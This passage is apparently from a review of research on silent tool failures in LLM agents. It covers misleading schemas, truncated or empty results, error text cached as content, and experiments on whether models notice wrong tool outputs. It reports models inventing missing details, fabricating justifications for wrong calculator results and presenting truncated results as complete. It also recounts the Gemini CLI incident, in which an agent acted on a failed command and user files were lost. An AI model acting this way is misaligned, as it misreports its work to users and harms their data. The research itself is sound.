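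The wording of a parameter's description also affects whether models send an invalid value in the first place. One service described a parameter as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." It accepted 18 terms, and "engineering" was not among them. Across twelve models, all 88 attempts used a term that the service did not recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the schema as an enum, none of 89 attempts failed this way. For two parameters whose descriptions already listed every accepted term, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. The models could usually follow a list given in prose, but they could not guess the list from a single example. *Gecko*'s validator would probably not help here, because it is instructed to accept any value in the same category as an example.

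A list of accepted values that looks complete but isn't can cause a different problem. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" all 23 times. The request was valid, so schema validation could not catch this content error, and the search returned plausible cars. Adding the missing code to an enum eliminated the error.

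### How models fill in parameters

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* suggests that content errors are more common, at least in models from 2022 to 2024. The researchers took 600 tool-use records for each of four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They altered the user's question, the tool documentation or the tool's output in 15 ways and compared the resulting parameters with the original correct ones.

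Invented parameter names, which a strict tool can reject, appeared in fewer than 4% of cases under every alteration. Values that did not fit the user's task were far more common. When the researchers deleted one detail from the user's question, 42 to 59% of cases had such a value, because the models tended to make up the missing detail instead of asking for it. The deletion did not account for all of these errors, since GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini made them in about a fifth of cases even after a cosmetic change to the names in a tool's output.

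When the documentation gave wrong data types, three of the four models sent a value that did not fit the task in 38 to 49% of cases. All four sent values that broke the tool's specification in 21 to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 7% under any other alteration. These are context errors under the rule that assigns an error to the earliest faulty part, since the models were following bad documentation.

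Some deletions did no harm. If a question asked for "Japanese language (ja)" and the code "ja" was deleted, the model could still infer it from the rest of the phrase. In other cases, the model first called another tool that could look up the missing detail.

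## Wrong outputs from tools that report success

A request can be right in every detail and still bring back a bad result. Suppose the model asks the catalogue for every record that meets condition A and names the filter correctly. The service finds all 120 records and sends this reply:

```
{"status": "ok", "records": [ ...100 records... ]}
```

A service with 120 matching records might return at most 100 in one reply and leave the other 20 for a second page. A model that counts the records in the first reply gets 100, and the only clue that any are missing is the round number. A field such as `"total": 120` or a link to the next page could help the model recognize that the reply is incomplete.

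### Missing records and missing fields

Singh and colleagues found such a limit in EMDB, a public archive of electron-microscopy data. A search returns at most 1,000 of the archive's more than 61,000 records, so a search that matched everything would return less than 2% of them.

A single field can also go missing. The website of BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, names the organism for a model called iRC1080. The API returns a null value instead, roughly like this:

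```
{"model": "iRC1080", "organism": null}
```

A null in an organism field can mean that the organism is unknown, that the field does not apply, or that the API failed to supply the value. The null still shows that the field is empty. If a wrapper drops the field, the model can't tell that it ever existed unless an output schema requires it or the model has seen a fuller record. Tools sometimes omit units too. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returns expression values without stating which of two common units they are in, so an agent has to guess.

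Privacy filters cause a related problem when they overwrite a value returned by the database. Numeric placeholders are harder to notice than text such as "[REDACTED]". Some older datasets use -999 for a missing value, which looks odd as a bank balance but might pass as a change in balance. If a filter writes 0, the balance is plausible, and nothing in the reply would show that the value had been replaced.

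### Empty results

An empty list is the hardest reply to interpret, because it has no content to check. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, displays "No Results Posted" on its website when a trial has not reported any outcomes. According to Singh and colleagues, the ToolUniverse wrapper returns a success status and an empty set of outcomes, without that notice, so the reply could equally come from a failed lookup:

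```
{"status": "ok", "outcomes": []}
```

An empty result can also mean that the tool had no permission to look. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty file system and a loose connection. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that blocks scheduled jobs from some locations unless the user grants them access. The same rule blocked the diagnostic programs, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis scripts recorded as normal. The operating system's log finally showed the refusals. The diagnostic programs now save error messages separately and label a refusal as `sandbox_denied`, which distinguishes it from an empty result.

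### Stale and corrupted values

A stale result was correct at some earlier time. The count from the catalogue's week-old index might arrive like this:

```
{"status": "ok", "count": 26, "index_date": "2026-11-27"}
```

The date helps only if the model has today's date and a reason to think the catalogue has changed since. A missing version number causes a similar problem. The API for InterPro, which classifies proteins, does not include the version of the scanning program that produced a match, so an agent cannot tell an old match from a new one.

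A corrupted value was never correct. Whether anything in the reply can reveal it depends on what else the reply contains. Here is an invented order from an online shop:

```
{"order_status": "delivered",
 "items": [{"price": 40}, {"price": 25}],
 "payment": 56}
```

The prices add up to 65, so one of the three numbers is probably wrong, unless a discount explains the difference, but the reply does not show which one. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) planted faults of this kind in a simulated shop, along with order statuses that the shop does not use. But if the tool returned only one item's price, and a fault had changed it from 25 to 52, nothing in the reply would contradict it.

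### An error page read as content

Wu's record of the "Hugging Face platform crisis" shows how an explicit error can turn into a silent one inside a system where most parts were working as designed. A nightly job used a language model to extract noteworthy points from about 290 notes, and then used a model again to look for themes across them. The failure went like this:

1. One note contained text scraped from the web with a malformed character in it.
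2. The program that prepared the request for the model crashed on that character halfway through writing, which left an incomplete request.
3. The next component rejected the request with an HTTP 400.
4. A logging function wrote the error message to standard output, the channel that programs normally use for their results. Error messages have a separate channel.
5. The script that had started the step treated everything on standard output as the extracted points, and saved it in a cache.
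6. The second model received a cache full of lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", with instructions to find themes, and wrote its analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The cached text still contained the words "HTTP Error", so searching for that phrase would have caught the problem, but the model's instructions steered it away from noticing the problem. A cache full of error messages looks like a topic, whereas a single one among hundreds of notes would look out of place. Wu later added several defences and credits most of the repair to one of them, a few characters of code that sent the log messages to the error channel.

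### Actions that did not happen

When a tool changes something instead of looking something up, the reply is often no more than a confirmation:

```
{"status": "ok", "message": "Job scheduled"}
```

The model can't tell from this text whether the job is on the schedule, so it has to read the schedule. Wu describes a script that installed scheduled jobs without checking whether the installation had worked, and displayed a green tick after the operating system had rejected the change. Another script reported a successful restart without testing whether the restarted service was running.

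A better-known case may also belong here. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new one. According to a WinBuzzer report in the AI Incident Database, the agent could not rename a folder it was inside, so it proposed creating the new folder first. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent ran a series of move commands as if the folder existed, after which the files were gone.

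It is less clear what happened to the files. According to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, Windows treats a move to a folder that does not exist as a request to rename the file, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it. Several commenters disputed this in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's account, which the site frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files at once to a missing folder and reports an error. Another noted that the overwriting should have left one file under the new name, but the recorded output showed none. Gupta had warned readers that the technical analysis came partly from an AI and asked experts to check it.

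It is also uncertain whether the failure to create the folder was silent. Gemini's explanation that the command "likely failed silently" was a guess made afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* entry describes the agent as misinterpreting a failed command, which would also fit an explicit error that the agent overlooked. In either case, listing the parent folder before the first move would have shown that the new folder did not exist.

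A write can also succeed but have effects that don't appear in its confirmation. The agent in Wu's system once saved notes in a file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name the software reserved for a control file. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a fixed code when nothing needed attention. The software removed this code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours.

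### Tools that are trained models

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If the rules and the data are right, it answers every valid request correctly. If it has a bug, it usually gives the same wrong answer to the same request until someone fixes the code. Object detectors, speech recognisers and language models instead learn their behaviour from training examples. Their accuracy on test data is rarely 100%, and errors can occur even when the input is good and there is no faulty line of code to fix.

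The robot's detector that labelled a tomato as an apple might have returned this:

```
{"status": "ok", "label": "apple", "confidence": 0.94}
```

The status is accurate because the detector ran properly. The confidence figure is the detector's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. If the detector is well calibrated, about 94% of the labels with this score are correct, and the tomato is among the other 6%. Many trained models are overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data, which makes their scores unreliable. Repeating the call with the same photograph would probably give the same label, so a photograph from another angle is a better test. A speech recogniser that transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" gives even less sign of the error if it returns only a transcript, since both words make a sensible sentence.

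Small error rates add up over a long task. If a tool is wrong in 2% of calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 calls is

```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64
```

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A detector that confuses tomatoes with apples will do so repeatedly in a kitchen full of tomatoes, and may make no errors in an office.

When the tool is a language model, even the format of its output can vary. One program in Wu's system read a model's output by position and expected every item to be three lines long. Occasionally the model left out a line, which moved every later field up one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. Wu's system also used a language model to review the previous day's messages for faults. This model found real problems, including a fabrication, but the way it sampled the text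 also led it to report that a complete message had been cut short.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in ToolUniverse by deliberately searching for them. They sampled 63 biology resources at random. A coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each resource and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. It then wrote a test query for each suspected fault. The queries asked for ordinary scientific information and did not mention the fault, so the researchers could observe what an agent would do without a warning. A different agent, running a smaller Gemini model, answered the queries through ToolUniverse. The researchers ran four more queries for each fault that appeared on the first attempt and two more for each one that did not.

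Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and repeated the calls. Each test targeted a suspected fault, and the researchers confirmed 91 (46%) as real failures. More than half of the test cases were real failures in seven of the resources, and Expression Atlas had the highest share at 75%.

In the 77 failures that arose in APIs and wrappers, the usual problem was a partial gap, where the API or wrapper worked but left out some of the fields, filters or records available on the website. Of the other 14 failures, three had no clear location, and the rest came from the underlying resource or from the agent's reading of a good result. In one of these, the agent received a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a database of sites where proteins bind to DNA, and took it for a raw count. The score is a measure of statistical significance:

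```
score = −10 × log10(q)
```

*q* is roughly the expected share of false positives among results at least this strong, so a score of 500 means *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰. The score was correct, but the formula was in the documentation and not in the data the agent received.

A wrapper can make a small limitation more serious by removing the information that would reveal it. BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, supplies estimates of each genome's completeness and contamination with foreign DNA, but the wrapper omits them. An agent choosing a genome for comparison then cannot tell a poor one from a good one, and its choice affects every later step of the analysis. The wrapper for ClinVar, which collects reports on human genetic variants, similarly drops the field showing which reports count towards a variant's overall classification.

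The agent can then make the error still worse by presenting what it received as complete. Singh and colleagues call this "silent amplification". EMDB's limit is harmless if the user knows about it, but an agent that describes the 1,000 records as all the matches makes a false statement about the archive. The researchers also noticed, though they did not measure it, that the agent generally told the user about explicit errors such as a refused login but often did not mention that a result might be cut short.

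### Silent failures in a production system

The audit looked for faults on purpose. Wu's study instead covers 22 incidents that happened in daily use, in a system with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight providers of language models. They fall into Wu's five classes as follows:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | A messaging app folded any message longer than about 4,000 characters |
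| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Omissions in operation | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

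Six other environment quirks were part of larger incidents. The classes cover the whole system, and many of the incidents, such as the job missing from the schedule, did not involve a model calling a tool. Swallowed errors and polluted context are closest to the tool failures described above, and one can follow the other. The quota error lost its cause in three steps. One component wrapped it in a general 502, the next did not read the accompanying explanation, and the last kept only the code and a short phrase. If a language model had read the result instead of a person, it would have had very little to work with except the code.

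A script can fabricate output without a language model. When the model behind a weekly review failed, a simple script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review. The script also wrote `"llm": true` into the status file whether or not a model had produced the text. The results looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

A person reading the system's output was the first to catch roughly 70% of the silent failures, often from a vague impression that, for example, a digest looked shallow. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 13 of the 15 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class.

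The comparison somewhat understates how many faults the tests catch, because Wu counted only failures that had got past them. Wu also describes the shares as qualitative and suggests that this user, who set aside half an hour each week to read the output, may have been unusually attentive. The count also omits any failures that nobody had noticed by the time the study ended.

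## Why silent failures are harder to reason about

A model in the middle of a task has to notice silent failures itself, often with much less information than the people who read the output of Wu's system. Sun and colleagues divide the work of handling these failures into three tasks. *Detection* means noticing that an output is wrong and judging whether the error is large enough to matter. *Fault assignment* means working out which tool call went wrong, and whether the input, the context or the tool itself was at fault. *Recovery planning* means choosing whether to refine the input and context or replace the tool.

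They argue that explicit error signals "can obviate all three problems". Their experiments cover only silent errors and so do not test this claim. Whether it holds depends heavily on what the error message contains.

### What an error message supplies

Here is what three possible replies from the catalogue would give the model for each task:

| Task | Unknown filter "cond_b". Valid filters: condition_a, condition_b | Internal error | 120 |
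|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The call failed | The call failed | No sign of a failure |
| Fault assignment | The filter's name is wrong | Possibly the service, possibly the request | No information |
| Recovery planning | Send the listed name | No guidance | No information |

The detailed message supports the claim. It doesn't show whether the model or the documentation introduced the wrong name, but the repair is the same either way.

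When a tool returns "Internal error", the model can tell that the call failed, but not why. There is no count that it could mistake for an answer. The phrase suggests a fault in the service, but the request may have caused the crash, for example by including a character that the service's code can't handle. In that case the same request will fail every time, whereas if the service was briefly overloaded, a second attempt will probably work. If the call was a payment, the model also can't tell from the message whether the payment went through before the crash. Vague messages do less harm when the model can find the fault itself, as the newer models in Xu and Wu's tests usually could.

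Planning can be difficult even after a clear error message. In the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu and colleagues made some explicit errors temporary, so that they disappeared after the first call, and others permanent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 70% of tasks with working tools and 68% with a temporary error, but only 35% with a permanent one, which usually forced it to find another route or stop. Explicit errors can also go undetected, as the invented Hugging Face crisis in Wu's system shows.

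Sun and colleagues' claim therefore seems right for detection in most cases, but for the other two tasks only when the message identifies the fault and a remedy is available. After a silent failure, the model still has to do all three tasks, and nothing prompts it to start the second and third until it detects a sign of a problem.

### Detection as comparison with an expectation

A model can recognise an explicit error just by reading it. As Kraishan points out, this takes no knowledge of the subject, whereas a model can notice a corrupted value only if it has some expectation of what the value should be. For example, it might notice that a fuel level is higher than the tank can hold, or that a list is shorter than it was a moment ago.

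The model doesn't have the ideal output *o\**, so it can't measure how far a tool's output is from it and has to compare the output with an expectation instead. Sun and colleagues give the example of 120 × 131, which is 15,720. Someone who can't work this out mentally can still expect a result of around 10,000 that ends in zero. They would notice that 157,200 is too large and that 15,723 doesn't end in zero, but 15,820 would meet both expectations. With a tighter expectation, the model would catch more errors, but it would also reject correct results whenever the expectation was wrong.

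The most direct way for a model to check a tool's output is to compare it with its own estimate of the answer, but that estimate tends to be best where the model needs the tool least. Sun and colleagues found that models caught calculator errors most easily in problems they could solve unaided, although the larger models also caught errors in many problems they could not. A model has no such estimate for a database it has never seen. Dip and colleagues used invented records in their catalogue, so no model could know a count from its training data. An estimate can also be out of date, in which case the tool is right and the model is wrong. A model may also abandon a correct estimate. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a test called ClashEval in which models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved text in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the error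 was more implausible.

Limits on possible values catch some errors, such as a count of 500 from the catalogue of 400 records or a negative stock count, without any estimate of the correct value. But they miss any wrong count from 0 to 400, and they miss many corrupted measurements that are still possible values. If a 50-litre tank held 20 litres, a change of 20 to 60 percent, as in Kraishan's tests, would give a reading between 8 and 32 litres, which would still fit in the tank. A limit can also be wrong, since some stock systems deliberately record negative numbers when a shop has sold items it has not yet received.

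A tool's confidence score doesn't help when the tool gives a wrong answer a high score, as the detector did when it labeled a tomato an apple. Most databases and web services don't return a confidence score. Sun and colleagues had to construct one for their broken calculator, based on how many characters differed between the wrong answer and the right one. A real calculator couldn't compute this score without already having the right answer, so their results with it are a poor guide to how much a real tool's confidence score would help.

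One tool or sense may contradict another. A robot's camera might show a cup in its gripper while a sensor in the gripper detects nothing, or a fact-checking tool might contradict a search result. The conflict needs explaining, but it doesn't show which source is wrong. Two tools can also agree because they share a fault. For example, two search services that use the same incomplete index will leave out the same records.

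Repeating a call can expose one of ToolMaze's temporary faults, but not a permanent one. The faults in Dip and colleagues' catalogue also repeated identically, and 74.9% of answers were wrong when models saw the result of a second identical query, compared with 74.0% when they saw only the first. Two matching results can even look like confirmation. Different results can also mislead, because a live database may gain records between calls. Some calls are also unsafe to repeat, since repeating a booking may create a second one.

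### What a single reply cannot reveal

Consider two catalogues of 400 records. In the first, 120 records meet condition A and 30 of those also meet condition B, but the service ignores the second filter. In the second, all 120 records that meet condition A also meet condition B, and the service works properly. A request for records that meet both conditions brings the same reply from each:

```
{"status": "ok", "count": 120}
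```

The two replies are identical, so any check that uses only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, however capable the model is. Accepting the count misses the fault in the first catalogue, while rejecting it raises a false alarm in the second. Dip and colleagues likewise conclude that only extra queries can reveal the faults they tested.

Background knowledge can make one case more likely than the other. If condition B were that the patient was over 100 years old, 120 matches would be hard to believe. But in one of Dip and colleagues' questions, the conditions are that a sample comes from a tumour and that it passed quality control, and every tumour sample could plausibly have passed.

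It would also help if the service listed the filters it had applied, or returned the records themselves so that the model could see that many did not meet condition B. Dip and colleagues prevented this by making their catalogue return only counts. Even a list of records wouldn't show whether the service had left out a matching record.

If the model has only a count, it needs further queries. It could ask for the number of records that meet condition A alone, and then for the number that meet condition A but not condition B. The records that meet both conditions and the records that meet only the first should add up to the total for condition A:

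```
First catalogue (filter ignored):    120 + 120 ≠ 120
Second catalogue (filter working):   120 +   0 = 120
```

### Which part caused the 120

These queries show that the service ignored the second filter, but not why. The model may have misspelt a correctly documented name (an input error) or copied an outdated name from the documentation (a context error). Or it may have used the right name for a field that the service's index does not cover, so the service ignores any filter on it (a tool error).

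Assume that the service ignores names it doesn't recognise. Here is the count that each further test would return:

| Test | Misspelt filter | Outdated documentation | Faulty index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reverse the second condition | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Use the name in the documentation | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Use the name in the service's current parameter list | 30 | 30 | 120 |

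Repeating the request and reversing the condition can't show whether the cause is a misspelled filter name, outdated documentation or a faulty index. The model can easily identify a misspelling by comparing its request with the documentation, without making another call. To tell outdated documentation from a faulty index, it needs a more reliable source for the filter's name. Without a current parameter list, it could guess names, but the service returns 120 for every wrong guess, so a run of failed guesses is little evidence that the index is at fault.

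The cause matters because different faults need different repairs. Using the correct parameter name fixes an error caused by a misspelling or outdated documentation, but a faulty index requires another tool or an answer that the count can't be determined. Sun and colleagues warn that recovery methods which assume a cause in advance may not help if the fault lies elsewhere. However, the model doesn't always need to know the exact cause. If it takes the name from the current parameter list, it can fix either naming error without determining which one occurred.

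An error is harder to trace when it is discovered later. Suppose the model uses the 120 to plan storage space, and after five tool calls the total looks too high. With three possible sources of error for each call, the model has 15 to check. People with far more access also struggle to trace such errors, as Wu did with the failed backups.

### Whether it is a mistake to trust tools

Tools are usually right, so it is mostly reasonable for a model to accept the result of a single call. A model that has only the reply has no particular reason to doubt the 120. Accepting it becomes overtrust only when other evidence should have raised doubt, for example if the model had already received the same count for condition A alone.

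Doubt also has a cost. Suppose that 2% of results are faulty, and that a check catches 80% of the faulty results but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 results, 20 are faulty and the check flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 correct results. The share of alarms that are right is

```
16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 0.25
```

About three in four alarms are false, even though the check looks fairly accurate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

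Language models may raise more false alarms than the example assumes. Dip and colleagues gave a judge model the results of extra consistency queries. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the runs without one. If only 2% of runs had a fault, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

However, most tasks involve more than one call. At a fault rate of 2%, ten independent calls have about an 18% chance of at least one fault. The check would reduce the chance of an unflagged fault to about 4%, but it would also raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of the tasks where all ten results were correct.

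Faults also tend to cluster, so an average error rate can mislead. Even if a service is right in 98% of calls, a model with outdated documentation may get a wrong count every time it uses the old filter name.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose an alarm has a 25% chance of being right and one extra query would settle the matter. The query is worth making if a wrong answer would be more than four times as bad as making the query. This will often be the case, because extra queries usually take few resources. Withholding the answer is harder to justify, because it loses a correct answer in three out of four alarms. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems unlikely for a user who is curious about the size of a collection, but a laboratory about to order expensive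 materials for 120 samples might well prefer no answer.

Dip and colleagues calculated similar thresholds for a harness that withholds results after a failed check, using only runs with a fault. For counts, withholding was better than having no check if the harm of a wrong answer was more than 0.2 times the value of a correct one. Withholding lost few correct answers, since models without the harness got only 16% of those counts right. For lists of records with types of fault the harness was not designed for, the threshold was 1.9. Without the harness, 57% of those lists were correct despite the fault, and the harness withheld most of them.

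### The comparison with people

Researchers have studied similar mistakes in people who work with automated systems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Misuse can be just as serious, as when the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for about 24 hours and ran aground.

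Liu and Gao tested whether language models rely on tools in a similar way. They asked models to look for security flaws in functions written in C and C++, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

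A success status is also a kind of assurance, so this result may help explain why models accept silent failures. But a false assurance may be harder to refute than a false alarm. A model can disprove a false alarm by finding one check, but to disprove a false assurance it may have to search the whole function to confirm that a check is missing. The models could also test either claim against the code, which a model with only the 120 can't do.

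Kraishan finds a close parallel with human reliance, but cautions that the mechanism may differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links people's overreliance to a preference for mental shortcuts, and notes that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. It is unclear what accountability would mean for a model in the middle of a task. People also learn how a tool behaves over months of use, and may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. A model often starts each task with no record of a tool's past behavior, unless the harness provides one. This may explain why the false alarms in Liu and Gao's study did so little damage. The models judged one function at a time, so they could not have learned from earlier false alarms to ignore the next one.

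## Whether models notice a wrong result

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether language models would notice that a calculator was giving them wrong answers. The models are now old, but the test shows how much the result depends on how researchers ask the question.

### A broken calculator

The researchers generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), from three random whole numbers and two operations. The easiest equations used numbers between −20 and 20, and the hardest used numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The researchers gave the model an equation and the calculator's result, told it to refer to that result, and asked for its reasoning, followed by an answer. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the calculator might be wrong.

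The researchers altered each result in one of three ways. If the right answer was 25, they might replace a digit (21), insert or remove digits (205), or flip the sign (−25). The models answered this share of the equations correctly:

| Model | Best result without a calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
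| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

GPT-3.5 lost almost 63 percentage points, although the paper's main text gives the largest drop as 47 points, for Command-R. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

The comparison exaggerates the damage somewhat. The column without a calculator gives the best result from three prompts. GPT-3.5's best prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the broken-calculator figures come from a plainer prompt. GPT-3.5 got 61.0% right when asked only for the answer, with no calculator and no request for reasoning, which would make the fall about 38 points. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it got 87% right even with the broken calculator.

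Sun and colleagues then tried three kinds of warning. The first was a disclaimer, "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the output. The second added the artificial confidence score that the researchers had calculated from the right answer. The third was a checklist of whether the sign, the size of the number, the last digit and all the other digits were correct.

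With the plain prompt, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 23% to 53% and Command-R+ from 57% to 76%. Command-R didn't improve, and the confidence score lowered Gemini-1.5 from 84% to 76%. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81%. Most of these models could evidently do the arithmetic well enough to catch the errors, but often didn't check the results without a cue in the prompt.

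### Accepting or rejecting a result

A model can notice that a result is wrong without being able to correct it. To test only whether models notice errors, the researchers mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones and asked the models to accept or reject each one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without any warning, GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 judged 92% of the results correctly, compared with 79% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for Command-R.

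Without a warning, the smaller models mostly erred by accepting bad results. Adding a warning pushed them towards rejecting everything, including many correct results. Step-by-step reasoning could also cause false alarms. On the prompt without a warning, it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 70%. Across the models, most errors with step-by-step prompts were rejections of correct results, because the model had miscopied a number from the equation in its working.

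Asking a model whether to accept a result hints that the result may be wrong, so these scores probably overstate what the same models would notice unprompted.

The number of changed characters predicted rejection better than the size of the numerical error did. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 most easily spotted a flipped sign, GPT-3.5 and Command-R an extra or missing digit, and Command-R+ a wrong last digit. All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million.

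### A household robot

Sun and colleagues also used errors that tools made on their own. In ALFRED, a simulated household, a robot used an object detector to list what it could see and a planner to propose its next action. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Pro to accept or reject 214 outputs from the detector and 490 from the planner.

Each prompt contained an image from the robot's camera, the robot's task and progress so far, the tool's documentation and the tool's output. The model had to reject a planned action if the action would fail, and reject a list of objects if the list contained an error that mattered to the task. The checklist for the planner described common failures, such as trying to pick up an object that was too far away or walking into an obstacle.

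The researchers reported F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best scores were 69 for the detector, by GPT-4o, and 65 for the planner, by Gemini. These are modest, since a model that rejected every output would score 67 for spotting bad outputs if half of them were bad. The checklist helped most with the planner, where it raised Gemini's score without step-by-step reasoning from 49 to 63.

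False alarms were again common with the detector. The models rejected many lists that contained only harmless mistakes, such as a mislabelled loaf of bread when the robot needed an apple, and they did very badly on lists with no mistakes. They could often tell that something was wrong but had trouble judging whether it mattered, which Sun and colleagues' definition of an error expresses through the threshold ε.

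### Faults in the middle of a task

In the calculator and robot tests, the model had one output to consider. In October 2026, Kraishan studied agents that encounter a fault during a longer task. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated file systems, trading accounts, vehicles and other services. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had an ordinary instruction-following model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

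All tools worked in a fifth of the 1,920 trials. In each of the others, Kraishan set up one of four faults: a timeout, an unavailable tool, a rejected parameter or a corrupted value. The fault happened at most once, and afterwards the tools worked normally. The analysis leaves out 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

A separate language model judged whether the agent had noticed. It read one tool call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

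| Fault | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Unavailable tool | 91.2% |
| Rejected parameter | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% |
| None | 26.8% |

Overall, agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems. The rates for the three kinds of error are almost identical, even though the agent should respond differently to each. This fits Kraishan's explanation that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to the content.

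The last row is important for reading the others. It covers calls that had succeeded, and agents still reported a problem in more than a quarter of them. Some of the 58.8% were therefore probably not reactions to the corrupted value. If these spurious reports are just as common when there is a fault, the share of faults that agents really noticed is

```
corrupted value:   (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44
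explicit error:    (0.913 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.88
```

By this rough estimate, agents noticed a little under half of the corrupted values. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, and Kraishan's 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% runs from 46% to 71%.

The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their ordinary counterparts to notice a fault, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after one. They recovered about as often. The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, where the reasoning model treated 67.5% of faults as problems, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary model. The Claude result depends on the method of analysis, and the DeepSeek difference is too small to be sure of. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran.

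Kraishan repeated the trials with the two Claude models, adding a prompt instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The agents treated 59.6% of corrupted values as problems, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The disclaimer in the calculator test had a much larger effect, but it concerned a single result, while these agents also had to keep track of a plan.

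Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended with the simulated environment in the same state as when that model did the same task without a fault. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was 60.4% after a corrupted value and similar after timeouts and rejected parameters. Only an unavailable tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

Corrupted values can do harm even in runs that count as recovered. Kraishan changed the value that the agent read but not the environment. If an agent reads the wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the simulated car still has the right amount of fuel, so the run counts as recovered.

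Overall, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of those where they did not. The rates are this close partly because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice but fairly easy to recover from by this measure. For the same kind of fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, although the link weakened once Kraishan controlled for the model.

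The figures for noticing all depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that spotted a wrong value and silently worked around it would count as having missed it. The judge may also have made mistakes, since it disagreed with Kraishan's reading in 14% of the 92 trials that both coded.

### When a model doubts a result and uses it anyway

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures what ends up in the agent's answer. The researchers tested 14 models with three tools and corrupted the results of each one:

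- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. An editing model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer and removed the right one.
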